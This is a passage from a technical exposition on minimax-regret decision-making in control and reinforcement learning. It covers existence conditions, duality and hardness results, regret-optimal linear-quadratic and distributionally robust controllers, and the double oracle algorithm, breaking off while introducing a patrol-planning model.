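- −1 (so y receives 1) if x < y < x + 1/2;
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2;
- 1 otherwise.

The x player can guarantee an average payment of at least 1/3 by picking 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and no mix guarantees more. The y player can keep the average payment to at most 3/7 by picking 1/4, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and no mix guarantees a lower limit. Since 1/3 and 3/7 differ, the game has no value, even in mixed strategies, and it matters which player has to reveal a mix first.

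Collision penalties and trip switches have the same kind of jump as Sion and Wolfe's payoff, although that payoff is not a regret. Random disturbances often smooth these jumps. For example, if friction varies a little from lift to lift, the probability of dropping a box changes gradually with the torque, so the expected return is continuous.

### Policies become functions

So far we have mostly considered an agent that acts once. In a sequential problem with finitely many states, a deterministic policy is a list with one action for each state, and the set of such lists is compact whenever the action set is. With continuous states, such as joint angles and speeds, a policy is a function from states to actions, and a compact action set no longer guarantees a compact set of policies.

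Suppose a sensor reading s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an action a can be anything between −1 and 1, and the reward is a², so the best actions are −1 and +1. Policy n divides the range of readings into 2n equal intervals and alternates between +1 and −1 from one interval to the next. Each policy earns the maximum reward of 1, but the policies don't converge to any function as n grows, because the action at a typical reading keeps switching between +1 and −1.

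The existence proof needs the set of policies to be compact and the return to be continuous under the same definition of "close". If two policies are close only when their actions nearly agree at every reading, the striped policies have no limit, so the set is not compact. If two policies are close whenever their average actions over each interval of readings nearly agree, the set is compact and the striped policies converge to the policy that always outputs 0. But that policy earns 0, and the striped policies' returns do not approach 0, so the return is not continuous.

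In this example, constant full power also earns 1, so nothing is lost. But if the motor must also keep a cart near one spot, constant full power drives the cart away, so the controller has to alternate. With no limit on switching speed, switching faster always brings the return closer to the ideal without ever reaching it. Control engineers call this rapid switching chattering.

Two restrictions on the policies remove the problem. One is to require that every policy obeys

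|π(s) − π(s′)| ≤ K · |s − s′|

with the same constant K, which makes the policies equi-Lipschitz. On a compact state space, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem then guarantees that every sequence of such policies contains a part that converges at all states together. The other is to use a neural network with continuous activation functions and to keep its weights inside fixed bounds. The network has finitely many weights, so the set of permitted weights is compact, and a small change in the weights has a small effect on the action at every state. Clipping the weights achieves this. Weight decay, which merely penalises large weights, imposes no fixed bound.

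With either restriction, a minimax-regret policy exists within the class if the rewards and transition probabilities also vary continuously with states and actions, and either the horizon is finite or the rewards are bounded and discounted. But with K = 10 in the sensor example, the policy needs a fifth of the range of readings to go from full left to full right, which is a problem when there is an obstacle ahead. Narrowing the class also shrinks the menu of policies, which can change the recommendation.

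Continuity may also be too weak to be useful. If the dynamics double every small difference at each step, a change of one millionth in the first action grows to about one after 20 steps. The return is still a continuous function of the policy, but no practical search could distinguish it from a discontinuous one.

### From the worst environment to the worst belief

Instead of the agent committing first, nature could commit to a belief over θ, after which the agent picks the policy with the smallest expected regret under that belief. The worst-case Bayesian regret is the largest value that nature can force in this way. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, prove that it equals minimax regret over mixed policies:

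inf over mixed policies of sup_θ E[Reg(π, θ)] = sup over beliefs of inf_π E_θ[Reg(π, θ)].

Their theorem covers continuous states and actions, a finite horizon, and policies that use the whole history. It has three conditions:

- the set of possible θ is a compact metric space;
- regret is bounded;
- for each fixed policy, regret varies continuously with θ.

Buening and colleagues had earlier proved a version for finite states and actions with a known, deterministic reward. The extension works because the set of beliefs over a compact set is also compact, and expected regret is linear in both the belief and the mix of policies. Bongole and colleagues study cumulative regret, which here is Savage's regret over one long episode.

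The theorem shows that two numbers are equal, but not that any policy attains them. It applies even to the motor with the breaker, where the infimum on both sides is 0 and no setting reaches it.

The third condition requires more than continuous returns, because regret also depends on J*(θ). Suppose a controller amplifies a signal of strength θ, between 0 and 1, by a factor n and earns min(1, nθ). For each n, this return is continuous in θ. But if n has no upper limit, J*(θ) is 1 for every θ above 0 and 0 at θ = 0, so the regret of every n is discontinuous at θ = 0. If n is at most N, J*(θ) is min(1, Nθ), which is continuous.

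In the pushing example, where θ lies in [−1, 3], a belief that puts probability 1/2 on each end gives an expected regret of 2 + (a − 1)²/2. The minimum, at a = 1, is 2, which equals the minimax regret. Under a uniform belief, the smallest expected regret is only 2/3.

Any belief therefore gives a lower bound on minimax regret, and any policy gives an upper bound. This half of the theorem holds without any of the conditions. If an engineer has a controller whose largest regret is 2.1 and a belief whose smallest expected regret is 2, then no other controller's largest regret can be more than 0.1 lower. Computing the lower bound requires finding the best policy for the belief. If training finds a worse policy, the computed value is too high and may not be a lower bound.

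The theorem also helps in proofs, because Bayesian regret is often easier to bound. Bongole and colleagues start from known bounds for Thompson sampling, which draws a θ from its current belief and acts as if that θ were true. For a Lipschitz reward, they bound minimax regret by the Lipschitz constant L times a sum of Wasserstein distances, evaluated at the least favourable belief. Each distance compares the states and observations at one step under the optimal policy with those under Thompson sampling.

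### Regret does not split into steps

Dynamic programming computes a policy's return from the last step back to the first. Maximin can use the same method if the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that the uncertain quantities can vary independently at each state and action. Dynamic programming can then find the worst transition at each step separately. Real uncertainty is rarely rectangular. A box weighs the same throughout the lift, and Rigter gives the example of ocean currents, where the current at one place is evidence about the current nearby.

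Regret does not decompose so easily, even when the uncertainty is rectangular. Suppose a robot arm can decline a job and earn 0.5, or accept it. After accepting, it can lift fast, which earns 1 if the box is light and 0 if it is heavy, or slowly, which earns 0.4 in both cases. Suppose its policy is to accept and lift slowly. If the box is light, the best policy earns 1, so the regret is 0.6. If the box is heavy, the best policy declines and earns 0.5, so the regret is 0.1.

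Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to assign this regret to individual actions. Written for undiscounted rewards, their regret Bellman equation is

reg(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · [V*(s) − Q*(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · reg(s′)],

where V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a there. Each action incurs a charge equal to the amount by which it lowers the best return still available. When one unrolls the equation, the V* terms of neighbouring steps cancel, and what remains is the best return minus the policy's return. With a light box, accepting costs nothing and lifting slowly costs 0.6. With a heavy box, accepting costs 0.1 and lifting slowly costs nothing.

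The equation is exact for any one environment, but the method finds the worst case by allowing the environment to change at every step. In the example, the box would be heavy when the arm accepts and light when it lifts, for a total regret of 0.7, which is more than any single box causes. This happens even though the uncertainty is rectangular, as only the reward of the fast lift is unknown.

The 2020 paper nevertheless claimed that this method was exact for rectangular uncertainty. Rigter withdrew the claim in a correction attached to his thesis. The regret added at one state depends on the best return from the next state. The method computes that return in the environment chosen for the current state, but nature may choose a different environment at the next state.

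As an approximation, the method is still useful, and Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes make it less pessimistic by letting nature change the environment only every n steps. The agent commits to a short plan for those n steps, called an option, and a mixed-integer program finds the best one. As n grows, the result approaches the original problem. The paper also bounds how far the one-step version can overestimate a policy's largest regret, for tasks with a goal that the policy reaches in at most H steps on average:

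overestimate ≤ (δ_C + 2δ_V + 2δ_T · C_max · H) · H.

Here δ_C is the largest difference between environments in the expected cost of an action, δ_V is the largest difference in the best total cost from a state, δ_T measures the difference in transition probabilities, and C_max is the highest expected cost of one step. The bound is loose. With δ_C = 0.1, δ_V = 0.5, δ_T = 0.05, C_max = 1 and H = 20, it is 62, although the policy's total expected cost is at most 20.

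The experiments are more encouraging. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes ran tests on a rescue robot among swamps and obstacles at uncertain positions, a choice of medical treatments, and an underwater glider in the Norwegian Sea with 12 hourly forecasts of the currents. They report that the largest regret fell as n increased. An exact program for fixed, deterministic policies also did well on the robot and glider problems, but did not finish within 600 seconds on the medical problem.

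All three problems had few actions. The glider could choose from only 12 headings, although heading is a continuous quantity. Finer headings would require much more computation, because the paper estimates that the time to solve each mixed-integer program grows exponentially with the number of actions, and the number of reachable states also grows exponentially with n.

### How hard is it to minimise regret?

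Two papers from August 2026 suggest that no general shortcut exists. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with finitely many states and actions and memoryless policies that may randomise. Under rectangular uncertainty, an algorithm can compute a policy's worst-case return in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows moderately with the size of the problem. But checking whether the policy's largest regret stays below a given threshold is coNP-hard, and finding the policy that minimises the largest regret is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. A polynomial-time method for either regret task would also solve a large family of well-known problems for which nobody has found such a method.

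Without rectangularity, even checking a given policy is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real values of its variables. All of these problems can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory (they are in PSPACE), but the running time may be too long to be practical.

Regret is harder than return because the policy and its benchmark face the same unknown transitions. If two policies share no uncertain choice, nature can worsen one and improve the other separately. If they share one, nature has to compromise. In an example from the paper, an uncertain attempt fails with probability x. One policy then returns to the start and tries again, while the other gives up. With a discount factor of 1/2 and a success worth 2, trying again has a value of (1 − x)/(1 − x/4) and giving up has a value of 1 − x. If these are the only options, the regret of giving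 up is

x(1 − x)/(4 − x).

The regret is zero both when the attempt always succeeds and when it always fails. It is largest, at about 0.07, when x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. Testing only the extreme values of x is enough to find the worst-case return, but an algorithm that did this for regret would compute a maximum of zero.

For the result on checking a policy, Rigter's correction cites a 2016 theorem by Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow. Engelen and colleagues point out that the 2016 proof holds only for a restricted set of policies, and they give a proof without that restriction.

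Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove a similar result for a finite list of environments and deterministic, memoryless policies. They turn any formula of the standard logic problem 3-SAT into a list of environments for which a policy with zero regret exists only if some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether the minimax regret is zero is therefore NP-hard. Their exact algorithm, KAPS, rules out large groups of policies at once. On their benchmarks it was competitive with earlier methods, including a three-step version of Rigter's, and proved optimality much more often. But its search relies on the number of deterministic policies being finite, and continuous actions allow infinitely many.

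Both papers formally cover only finite states and actions, but the difficulty of finding a good randomised policy carries over to continuous actions. Any finite problem can be turned into a continuous one by making each new action a list of probabilities, one for each original action. These lists form a compact, continuous action set, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. A deterministic policy for the new problem is a randomised policy for the old one, so the new problem cannot be easier. However, the uncertainty is no longer rectangular for each continuous action, because actions in the same state share the same unknown quantities.

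One way to avoid part of the difficulty is to prepare several policies and choose among them once more is known about θ. Engelen and colleagues illustrate this with an actuator whose slip level p lies between 0 and 1. A single calibration of 1/2 has a largest regret of 1/4. Choosing among calibrations of 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces the largest regret to 1/16, and choosing among five equally spaced ones reduces it to 1/64.

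In both papers' experiments, adding a second policy gave the biggest improvement. For example, in a data-centre cooling problem where returns can reach 2,080, Engelen and colleagues found that this reduced the estimated largest regret from 14.28 to 3.86. These figures assume that somebody picks the right policy. Lutz and colleagues consider cases where an inspection reveals the environment just before deployment. Engelen and colleagues also tested an automatic selector that learns by trial. With ten policies and 10,000 trials, it identified the best one in only about half the runs, although its other choices were nearly as good.

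### Local search can settle on the wrong answer

Gradient methods avoid tables and enumeration, but following the slope can lead either player in the wrong direction. In the pushing example, the regret is (θ − a)²/2. Suppose the current push is 0 and a search for the worst environment starts at θ = −0.1. Moving θ downwards increases the regret, so the search ends at θ = −1, with a regret of 0.5. The true worst case is θ = 3, with a regret of 4.5. This failure is typical of problems where the return is linear in θ, because regret is then convex in θ and can have a separate peak at each end of the uncertainty set.

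The search does worse when both players move at once. Starting from a = 0 and θ = 1, the agent takes small gradient steps to reduce the regret, while nature uses the same learning rate to increase it. Then θ rises and a follows at the same speed until θ reaches its limit of 3. There a catches up, and the search settles at a = θ = 3, where the regret and both slopes are zero. A training log would record a worst-case regret of zero, but a push of 3 has a regret of 8 at θ = −1, four times the minimax regret.

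The agent's slopes can also be zero far from a good policy. In the handle problem with w = 1/2, a mix of two positions that both start close to 0 earns nothing if the handle is at 1. Moving the positions slightly doesn't change that, so the largest regret has a slope of zero. The same problem arises in the corridor for a policy that always turns left, because it must change at both junctions before it ever succeeds on the right-right route.

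The hardness results limit what convergence theorems for policy gradients can guarantee. A natural method for maximin alternates between finding the worst environment for the current policy and adjusting the policy to do better there. For finite problems with rectangular uncertainty, the first step takes polynomial time. For regret, the same step would solve the coNP-hard checking problem of Engelen and colleagues. A gradient method may still converge, or work well on particular problems, but unless P = NP it cannot be guaranteed to find the smallest regret in polynomial time on every problem. Rounding would not help, because the two cases in their construction for comparing policies differ by at least 1/n, where n is the number of variables in the logic formula.

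Replacing single actions and environments with mixes and beliefs removes the false peaks, because expected regret is linear in each. In the pushing example, a belief split between −1 and 3 leads the agent to a push of 1. The convergence theorem of Kroupa and Votroubek uses this structure, and it can cover continuous states as well as continuous actions. If the policy is a network with bounded weights, the weights lie in a compact set, and the theorem applies when regret is continuous in the weights and in θ. But the theorem assumes that each player can find a globally best response in every round, and gradient training may find only a local one.

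Nature's local response can also miss the worst environment, which makes the controller look better than it is, just as underestimating J*(θ) does.

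## When can a minimax-regret controller be computed exactly?

Most of these difficulties don't arise when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. Engineers can then find the minimax-regret controller by solving a few standard matrix equations, even though the actions can be vectors of any size. They need to know the dynamics, but not the disturbances that will hit the system, such as gusts of wind on an aircraft.

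At each step the state x changes according to

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B_u u_t + B_w w_t,

where u_t is the action, w_t is the disturbance, and A, B_u and B_w are known matrices. The cost is a weighted sum of squared states and squared actions. Because every step is linear, so is the whole episode. If we stack the weighted states into one long vector s, and do the same for the actions u and the disturbances w, then s = Fu + Gw and the cost is

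‖Fu + Gw‖² + ‖u‖².

The matrices F and G are lower triangular, since actions and disturbances affect only later states. The unknown θ is now the sequence w, and the return is minus the cost. The action set is unbounded, but the term ‖u‖² heavily penalizes very large actions, so a best action always exists.

### The clairvoyant controller

Suppose a controller knew all of w in advance. Setting the gradient of the cost to zero gives F*(Fu + Gw) + u = 0, where F* is the transpose of F. The best actions are therefore u = K₀w, with

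K₀ = −(I + F*F)⁻¹F*G.

This is the clairvoyant controller. Completing the square shows what any other choice of u costs:

‖Fu + Gw‖² + ‖u‖² = (u − K₀w)*(I + F*F)(u − K₀w) + w*G*(I + FF*)⁻¹Gw.

The last term doesn't depend on u and equals the clairvoyant controller's cost. The other term is the regret, which we can write as

Reg(u, w) = ‖(I + F*F)^{1/2}(u − K₀w)‖².

One formula therefore gives J*(θ) for every θ, and the regret is just a weighted squared distance from the clairvoyant actions.

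The simplest case has one step, with F = G = 1 and an action chosen before w is known. The cost is (u + w)² + u², the clairvoyant action is −w/2, and the regret is 2(u + w/2)². If w can be anything in [−1, 3], the clairvoyant action lies between −1.5 and 0.5. The minimax-regret action is the midpoint, u = −0.5, as in the pushing example. The largest regret is then 2, at both ends of the range, and the largest cost is 6.5, at w = 3.

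Minimising the worst cost instead gives u = −1. This lowers the worst cost to 5 but raises the largest regret to 4.5, which occurs at w = −1. The cost there is 5, whereas u = 0.5 would have given a cost of 0.5.

### Approximating a view of the future

With more than one step, a real controller sees some disturbances before it has to act, but never the future ones. Consider a random walk, x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, that starts at zero and runs for two steps, with cost x₁² + x₂² + u₀² + u₁². The clairvoyant actions are

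u₀ = −0.6w₀ − 0.2w₁,
u₁ = −0.2w₀ − 0.4w₁.

A real controller must choose u₀ before either disturbance and u₁ after seeing only w₀. It has no information at the start, so it sets u₀ = 0 and then only has to decide how strongly u₁ should react to w₀. If the disturbances are independent with mean zero, u₁ = −w₀/2 gives the lowest average cost, but its largest regret over all disturbances with w₀² + w₁² ≤ 1 is about 1.09. A stronger reaction, u₁ = −2w₀/3, reduces the largest regret to 1, and no controller does better. The stronger reaction helps because regret is largest when w₀ and w₁ have the same sign, and in that case it also offsets part of w₁ in advance.

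Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, solve the problem for an infinite horizon. They allow any disturbance sequence whose energy, the sum of its squares, is at most 1. Their method has three steps:

- Factor I + F*F into Δ*Δ, where both Δ and its inverse are causal (they use no future inputs). The regret of a controller u = Kw is then ‖ΔKw − ΔK₀w‖².
- Split ΔK₀ into a part that uses only past disturbances and a part that uses present and future ones. A real controller can reproduce the first part exactly.
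- Find the operator L that uses only past disturbances and comes closest to the second part, as measured by the largest error over all disturbances of unit energy.

The last step, approximating a function of the future by a function of the past, is a classical problem that Zeev Nehari solved in 1957. Ignoring the future part (L = 0) gives the lowest average cost under independent disturbances, but the largest error is usually smaller with a nonzero L. In the two-step example, L accounts for the change from −1/2 to −2/3.

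Sabag and colleagues also prove that nonlinear controllers can't improve on the best linear one. If nothing disturbs the system before a gust begins, the clairvoyant controller has already prepared for the gust, while every real controller has done nothing because it had nothing to react to. For the worst gust, this lack of preparation guarantees a minimum amount of regret, whatever the real controller does afterwards. Nehari's theorem shows that a linear controller can limit its total regret to exactly this minimum.

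The resulting controller is easy to run. It applies the ordinary linear-quadratic feedback −K_lqr·x_t and adds a correction computed from past disturbances, which it can infer from the states. To find the optimal regret, engineers first solve the standard Riccati equation, which gives a matrix P and the gain K_lqr. They then solve two linear equations,

Z = A_K Z A_K* + B_u(R + B_u*PB_u)⁻¹B_u*,
Π = A_K*ΠA_K + PB_wB_w*P,

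where A_K = A − B_uK_lqr and R is the weight on the actions. The smallest achievable value of the largest regret is the largest eigenvalue of ZΠ.

For the random walk over an infinite horizon, these equations give a regret of 1.37 and the controller

u_t = −0.618x_t − 0.276w_{t−1}.

The first term is the ordinary feedback, and the second is an extra push against the latest disturbance.

### Comparison with H2 and H-infinity control

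Control engineers have two older designs for this problem. H2 control minimises the average cost when the disturbances are independent noise. H-infinity control minimises the largest cost per unit of disturbance energy, which makes it the maximin rule for linear systems. For the infinite random walk, all three designs can be worked out by hand:

| Controller | Mean cost per step, independent noise | Largest cost per unit energy | Largest regret per unit energy |
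|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| H2 | 1.62 | 3.62 | 2.62 |
| Regret-optimal | 1.82 | 2.37 | 1.37 |
| H-infinity | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

The H2 controller does worst against a steady push in one direction, which independent noise almost never produces. The H-infinity controller fully cancels each disturbance at the next step, so its loss is always 2 per unit of energy. The clairvoyant controller's loss is only 0.2 when disturbances alternate in sign and nearly cancel by themselves. The regret-optimal controller has a regret of 1.37 for both slow and fast disturbances.

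Sabag and colleagues claim that their controller's average and worst-case costs are generally both close to the best possible, but their results only partly support this. On a random system with six states and two inputs, its average cost was 9.34, against 8.85 for H2. On an aircraft model, its average cost was 17% above that of H2 and its worst-case cost 4% above that of H-infinity. But its average cost was about 13 times that of H2 on a chemical reactor model and about 66 times on a helicopter model (71.9 against 1.09). Increases that large would be hard to justify for anyone who expects ordinary noise most of the time, even though the worst-case cost on the helicopter fell from 311 to 161.

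They also simulated a Boeing 747 in level flight at 40,000 feet, averaging each result over 30 runs. With independent noise, H2 performed best and the regret-optimal controller was close behind. When they added a small constant push, the regret-optimal controller performed best, and with a larger push, H-infinity did. The best controller changed in the same order as they made each disturbance more similar to the previous one. The regret-optimal controller therefore seems most useful when engineers don't know whether the disturbances will be closer to noise or to a steady push.

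### When only the distribution is uncertain

Guarding against every disturbance sequence of bounded energy is excessive if the disturbances are random and the engineers have some data about them. They can instead estimate a nominal distribution and allow for errors in the estimate. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Regret Optimal Control using the Wasserstein Distance* (Al Taha, Yan and Bitar, 2023) uses an uncertainty set that contains every distribution within type-2 Wasserstein distance r of the nominal one. This distance is the root mean square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The controller minimises the largest expected regret over this set.

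The ball contains infinitely many distributions of every shape, but for a linear controller u = Kw the regret is a quadratic function w*Cw, with C = (K − K₀)*(I + F*F)(K − K₀). Its expectation depends only on the averages of the products of disturbances, the second moments. If M₀ is the matrix of second moments under the nominal distribution, the largest expected regret over the ball equals

min over γ of γ(r² − Tr M₀) + γ² Tr(M₀(γI − C)⁻¹),

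where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and γ must exceed the largest eigenvalue of C. The search over distributions has become a search over one number. When there is a single disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the regret is c·w², the formula reduces to c(σ + r)². The worst distribution simply stretches the nominal one. With several disturbances, it stretches most in the directions where the regret is greatest.

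Al Taha and colleagues then optimise K and γ together in a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices for which standard solvers find the global optimum. This avoids the problem in the pushing example, where local search got stuck. The main restrictions are that the nominal distribution must have a density and the controller must be a linear function of past disturbances.

A smaller problem, in which the means and variances are known but a correlation is not, shows how minimax regret differs from minimax cost. The system takes one step, x₁ = x₀ + u₀ + w₀, and the cost is x₁² + c·u₀². The initial state x₀ and the disturbance w₀ each have mean 0 and variance 1, but their correlation ρ could be anything from −1 to 1. With c = 1.5, minimax regret gives u₀ = −0.4x₀ and minimax cost gives u₀ = −0.8x₀. The minimax-cost controller is optimal for ρ = 1, when the disturbance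 always makes the initial error worse. Its expected cost is then 2.4, compared with 2.8 for minimax regret. If ρ = −1, the disturbance cancels the initial error, and the expected costs are 1.6 for minimax cost and 0.4 for minimax regret. Minimax regret has the lower expected cost whenever ρ is below 1/2.

Al Taha and colleagues also tested the Wasserstein version on the random walk over ten steps. In each of 100 trials, they estimated the second moments from 50 sampled disturbance sequences and computed the minimax-regret and minimax-cost controllers for radii from 0 to 3. When the disturbances had mean zero, the minimax-regret controller had the lower average cost at every positive radius. When they had mean one, it was better at small radii and worse at large ones. In both cases, it had the lower average cost when each controller used its best radius, but finding that radius required knowing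 the true distribution, whereas an engineer would have to choose the radius from the data.

The semidefinite program grows with the horizon and soon becomes slow to solve. *Infinite-Horizon Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control* (Kargin, Hajar et al., 2024) avoids this by working with frequencies instead of time steps. The exact optimal controller needs infinitely many internal state variables, so no computer can run it in the usual step-by-step form. It still depends on a finite set of parameters, which the paper computes to any desired accuracy. A second convex program then finds a close approximation with as many internal variables as the engineer chooses. The infinite horizon also guarantees that the exact controller keeps the system stable, a guarantee that finite-horizon designs lack.

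An earlier paper, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon* (Kargin, Hajar and colleagues, 2023), shows that the controller approaches the H2 controller as the radius r shrinks to zero, and the regret-optimal controller of Sabag and colleagues as r grows without limit. Engineers can therefore choose a smaller radius if the regret-optimal controller performs too poorly under ordinary noise.

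### Noisy measurements

So far the controller has seen the state exactly. If it sees only noisy measurements, there may be no single clairvoyant controller to compare it with. Suppose a sensor reads y = w + v, where w is the disturbance and v is noise, and the controller applies u = −ky at a cost of (w + u)² + u². If the sensor is accurate (v = 0), k = 1/2 is best. If the reading is pure noise (w = 0), k = 0 is best. Seeing all the measurements in advance doesn't settle which case applies. *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (Goel and Hassibi, 2020) proves that no controller here, even one given all its measurements at the start, has the lowest cost for every combination of disturbance and noise.

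The designer must then choose a benchmark controller. Goel and Hassibi pick the non-causal controller with the lowest average cost under independent noise, and note that the one with the lowest worst-case cost would also be natural. *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (Hajar, Sabag and Hassibi, 2023) shows that the reduction to Nehari's problem works for any benchmark, but derives explicit formulas only for Goel and Hassibi's. The benchmark should be better than any controller that can be built, because otherwise the design could copy it and have zero regret.

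They tested the method on two random systems, with two and four states, and on two aircraft models. On the four-state system, its average cost was 6.7, compared with 5.7 for H2, and its worst-case cost was 4.1, compared with 3.7 for H-infinity. On one of the aircraft models, its average cost was nearly four times that of H2. The method had the same weakness in the tests with exact measurements.

Hajar, Kargin and Hassibi (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability*, combine noisy measurements with a Wasserstein ball. They tested their controller on a Boeing 747 model with four states, two inputs and two measurements. With a ball of radius 4, their controller had an expected regret of 141 under the distribution that was worst for it. Under the same distribution, the expected regret was 144 for the regret-optimal controller, 154 for H-infinity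 and 156 for LQG, the version of H2 control for noisy measurements.

The new controller was bound to come first because it minimises exactly this worst case, so the size of the gap is more informative than the ranking. The gap to LQG was about 10%. It was larger under each rival's own worst distribution, where the new controller's expected regret was 22% lower than LQG's and 17% lower than the regret-optimal controller's. The simulated flight lasted only ten steps of 0.1 seconds because longer horizons needed too much computation. The researchers expect larger gains over longer horizons but didn't test this.

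### Is the clairvoyant controller a fair benchmark?

No real controller can match the clairvoyant one. In the infinite random walk, even the best real controller has a regret of 1.37 per unit of disturbance energy, while the clairvoyant controller's total cost is at most 1. A large regret therefore doesn't show that a controller was badly chosen.

Sabag and colleagues defend the benchmark by comparing it with the usual one in online learning, the best fixed feedback gain chosen in hindsight. They see no good reason to single out fixed gains, and note that a real controller with memory might outperform them. Goel and Hassibi add that if the disturbances alternate between random and adversarial periods, no fixed controller does well throughout, so a controller that matches the best fixed one may still perform poorly.

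A stronger alternative is the best real controller that can be designed knowing the distribution of the disturbances but not their values. If θ stands for the distribution, the definition of J*(θ) implies this benchmark. The clairvoyant benchmark instead treats the disturbances themselves as θ, so regret against it also includes the loss from aleatoric uncertainty, which knowing the distribution could not remove.

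The choice of benchmark can change the recommended action. In the one-step example with an unknown correlation, Al Taha and colleagues also give the best real controller for each ρ, which is u₀ = −0.4(1 + ρ)x₀ when c = 1.5. If ρ can be anything between −1 and 1, both benchmarks lead to u₀ = −0.4x₀. If ρ is known not to be negative, the clairvoyant benchmark still gives −0.4x₀, but the benchmark that uses only the distribution gives −0.6x₀. The expected cost can exceed that of the best real controller by up to 0.4 with −0.4x₀, but by at most 0.1 with −0.6x₀.

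The clairvoyant benchmark gives the worse answer here because of the case ρ = 0, where x₀ contains no information about w₀ and even the best real controller has a regret of 0.4 relative to the clairvoyant one. The action −0.6x₀ would raise this regret to 0.5, so the minimax-regret controller avoids it, even though 0.4 of that 0.5 is unavoidable. The second benchmark seems more appropriate for engineers who want to know how much performance they lose by not knowing the distribution.

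The clairvoyant benchmark remains popular largely because it makes the mathematics easy. The same K₀ is best for every distribution, so its expected cost is linear in the second moments, and so is the expected regret of any fixed linear controller. If the benchmark is instead the best controller that cannot see the future, that controller changes with the distribution. Its expected cost is the minimum of many linear functions, which makes the regret convex in the moments. Finding the worst distribution then means maximising a convex function, which can have many local maxima.

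### Beyond known linear dynamics

All of these methods assume the engineers know A, B_u and B_w exactly. When they don't, completing the square still works for each possible set of matrices, but K₀ and the weight I + F*F depend on the unknown parameters, so a single Nehari problem no longer covers every case.

Even one step shows the difficulty. Take the cautious-control problem again, with x = 1 and an unknown gain b in [0, 2], and add u² to the cost, which becomes (1 + bu)² + u². The regret is

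(1 + b²)(u + b/(1 + b²))².

The best action is about u = −0.30, with a largest regret of 0.09, which a computer can find by trying many values of b. Checking only b = 0 and b = 2 would lead an engineer to choose u = −0.28 and compute a largest regret of 0.076. The true maximum for that action is 0.115, when the gain b is about 1.3. But in a longer episode, F contains products of the unknown matrices, and the number of combinations to try grows quickly with the number of unknown entries. Methods that learn an unknown linear system while controlling it usually measure cumulative regret instead.

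The other assumptions can fail too. The Boeing 747 models are linear approximations around steady, level flight, so the guarantees don't cover a stall. Real actuators also have limits, and a controller that clips its actions at those limits is no longer linear, so the optimality proof doesn't apply to it. Some later designs include limits on states and actions in the semidefinite program. For strongly nonlinear systems, or systems whose dynamics exist only as a simulator, engineers have no such formula for K₀ and have to estimate the best return in each environment by training.

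## How is minimax regret approximated with deep reinforcement learning?

Engineers must estimate the best return in each environment by training, and must also find the environment where their policy has the most regret. One approach treats this as a game between the agent and nature and solves it with growing lists of policies and environments. Another, called unsupervised environment design, trains a single policy on a stream of environments where its estimated regret is high. Both rely on gradient training to find good policies. Much of the evidence for the second approach comes from mazes with a few discrete moves.

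### The double oracle algorithm

Instead of the infinite table of regrets, the double oracle algorithm works with a small table and adds to it. McMahan, Gordon and Blum devised it for finite games in 2003, and Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, extended it to continuous ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the regret of every listed policy in every listed environment.
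2. Solve this finite game by linear programming, which gives a mix of the listed policies and a belief over the listed environments.
3. Find the best policy against that belief and the worst environment for that mix, searching the whole continuum each time.
4. Add both to the lists and repeat.

In the pushing example, simultaneous gradient steps got stuck at a push of 3 with θ = 3. Suppose the double oracle algorithm starts from that point, with 3 as the only entry on each list.

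- In round 1, the best push for θ = 3 is 3, which is already listed. The worst environment for a push of 3 is θ = −1, where the regret is 8.
- In round 2, nature's belief puts all its probability on −1, and the best push against that belief is −1.
- In round 3, both lists contain 3 and −1, and each player mixes them equally. The expected regret is 4. The best push against nature's belief is 1, with an expected regret of 2.
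- In round 4, the agent switches to the new push of 1, whose largest regret is 2.

The belief from round 3 proves that every policy's largest regret is at least 2. The push of 1 has a largest regret of exactly 2, so the search ends.

Each round gives a lower bound from the agent's best response and an upper bound from nature's, and the algorithm stops when the gap between them is within a chosen tolerance. Adam and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many rounds under Glicksberg's conditions, although the gap can widen in some rounds. In their tests, the algorithm converged much faster than fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices.

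For the global search in step 3, Adam and colleagues used a fine grid in one-dimensional games and mixed-integer programming in a resource-allocation game. In *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving*, Martin and Sandholm (2024) point out that a global search can be intractable when actions have many dimensions. Their alternative keeps a fixed number of actions for each player and improves the actions and their probabilities a little at every step. With one action per player, it reduces to the simultaneous gradient search that got stuck at 3. Using more actions per player should help, but the method doesn't check the whole continuum for a better response.

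### MIRROR and the ranger patrols

Xu and colleagues combined the double oracle algorithm with deep reinforcement learning in a method called MIRROR, which they tested on patrol planning. In MIRROR, each entry on the agent's list is a whole policy, trained as a neural network.

In their model, rangers divide their effort among squares of one kilometre by one kilometre. The effort a_i in square i lies between 0 and 1, and the total must stay within a budget. The probability that poachers set a snare in square i is

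p_i = logistic(θ_i + β · a_i′ + η · Σ a_j′),

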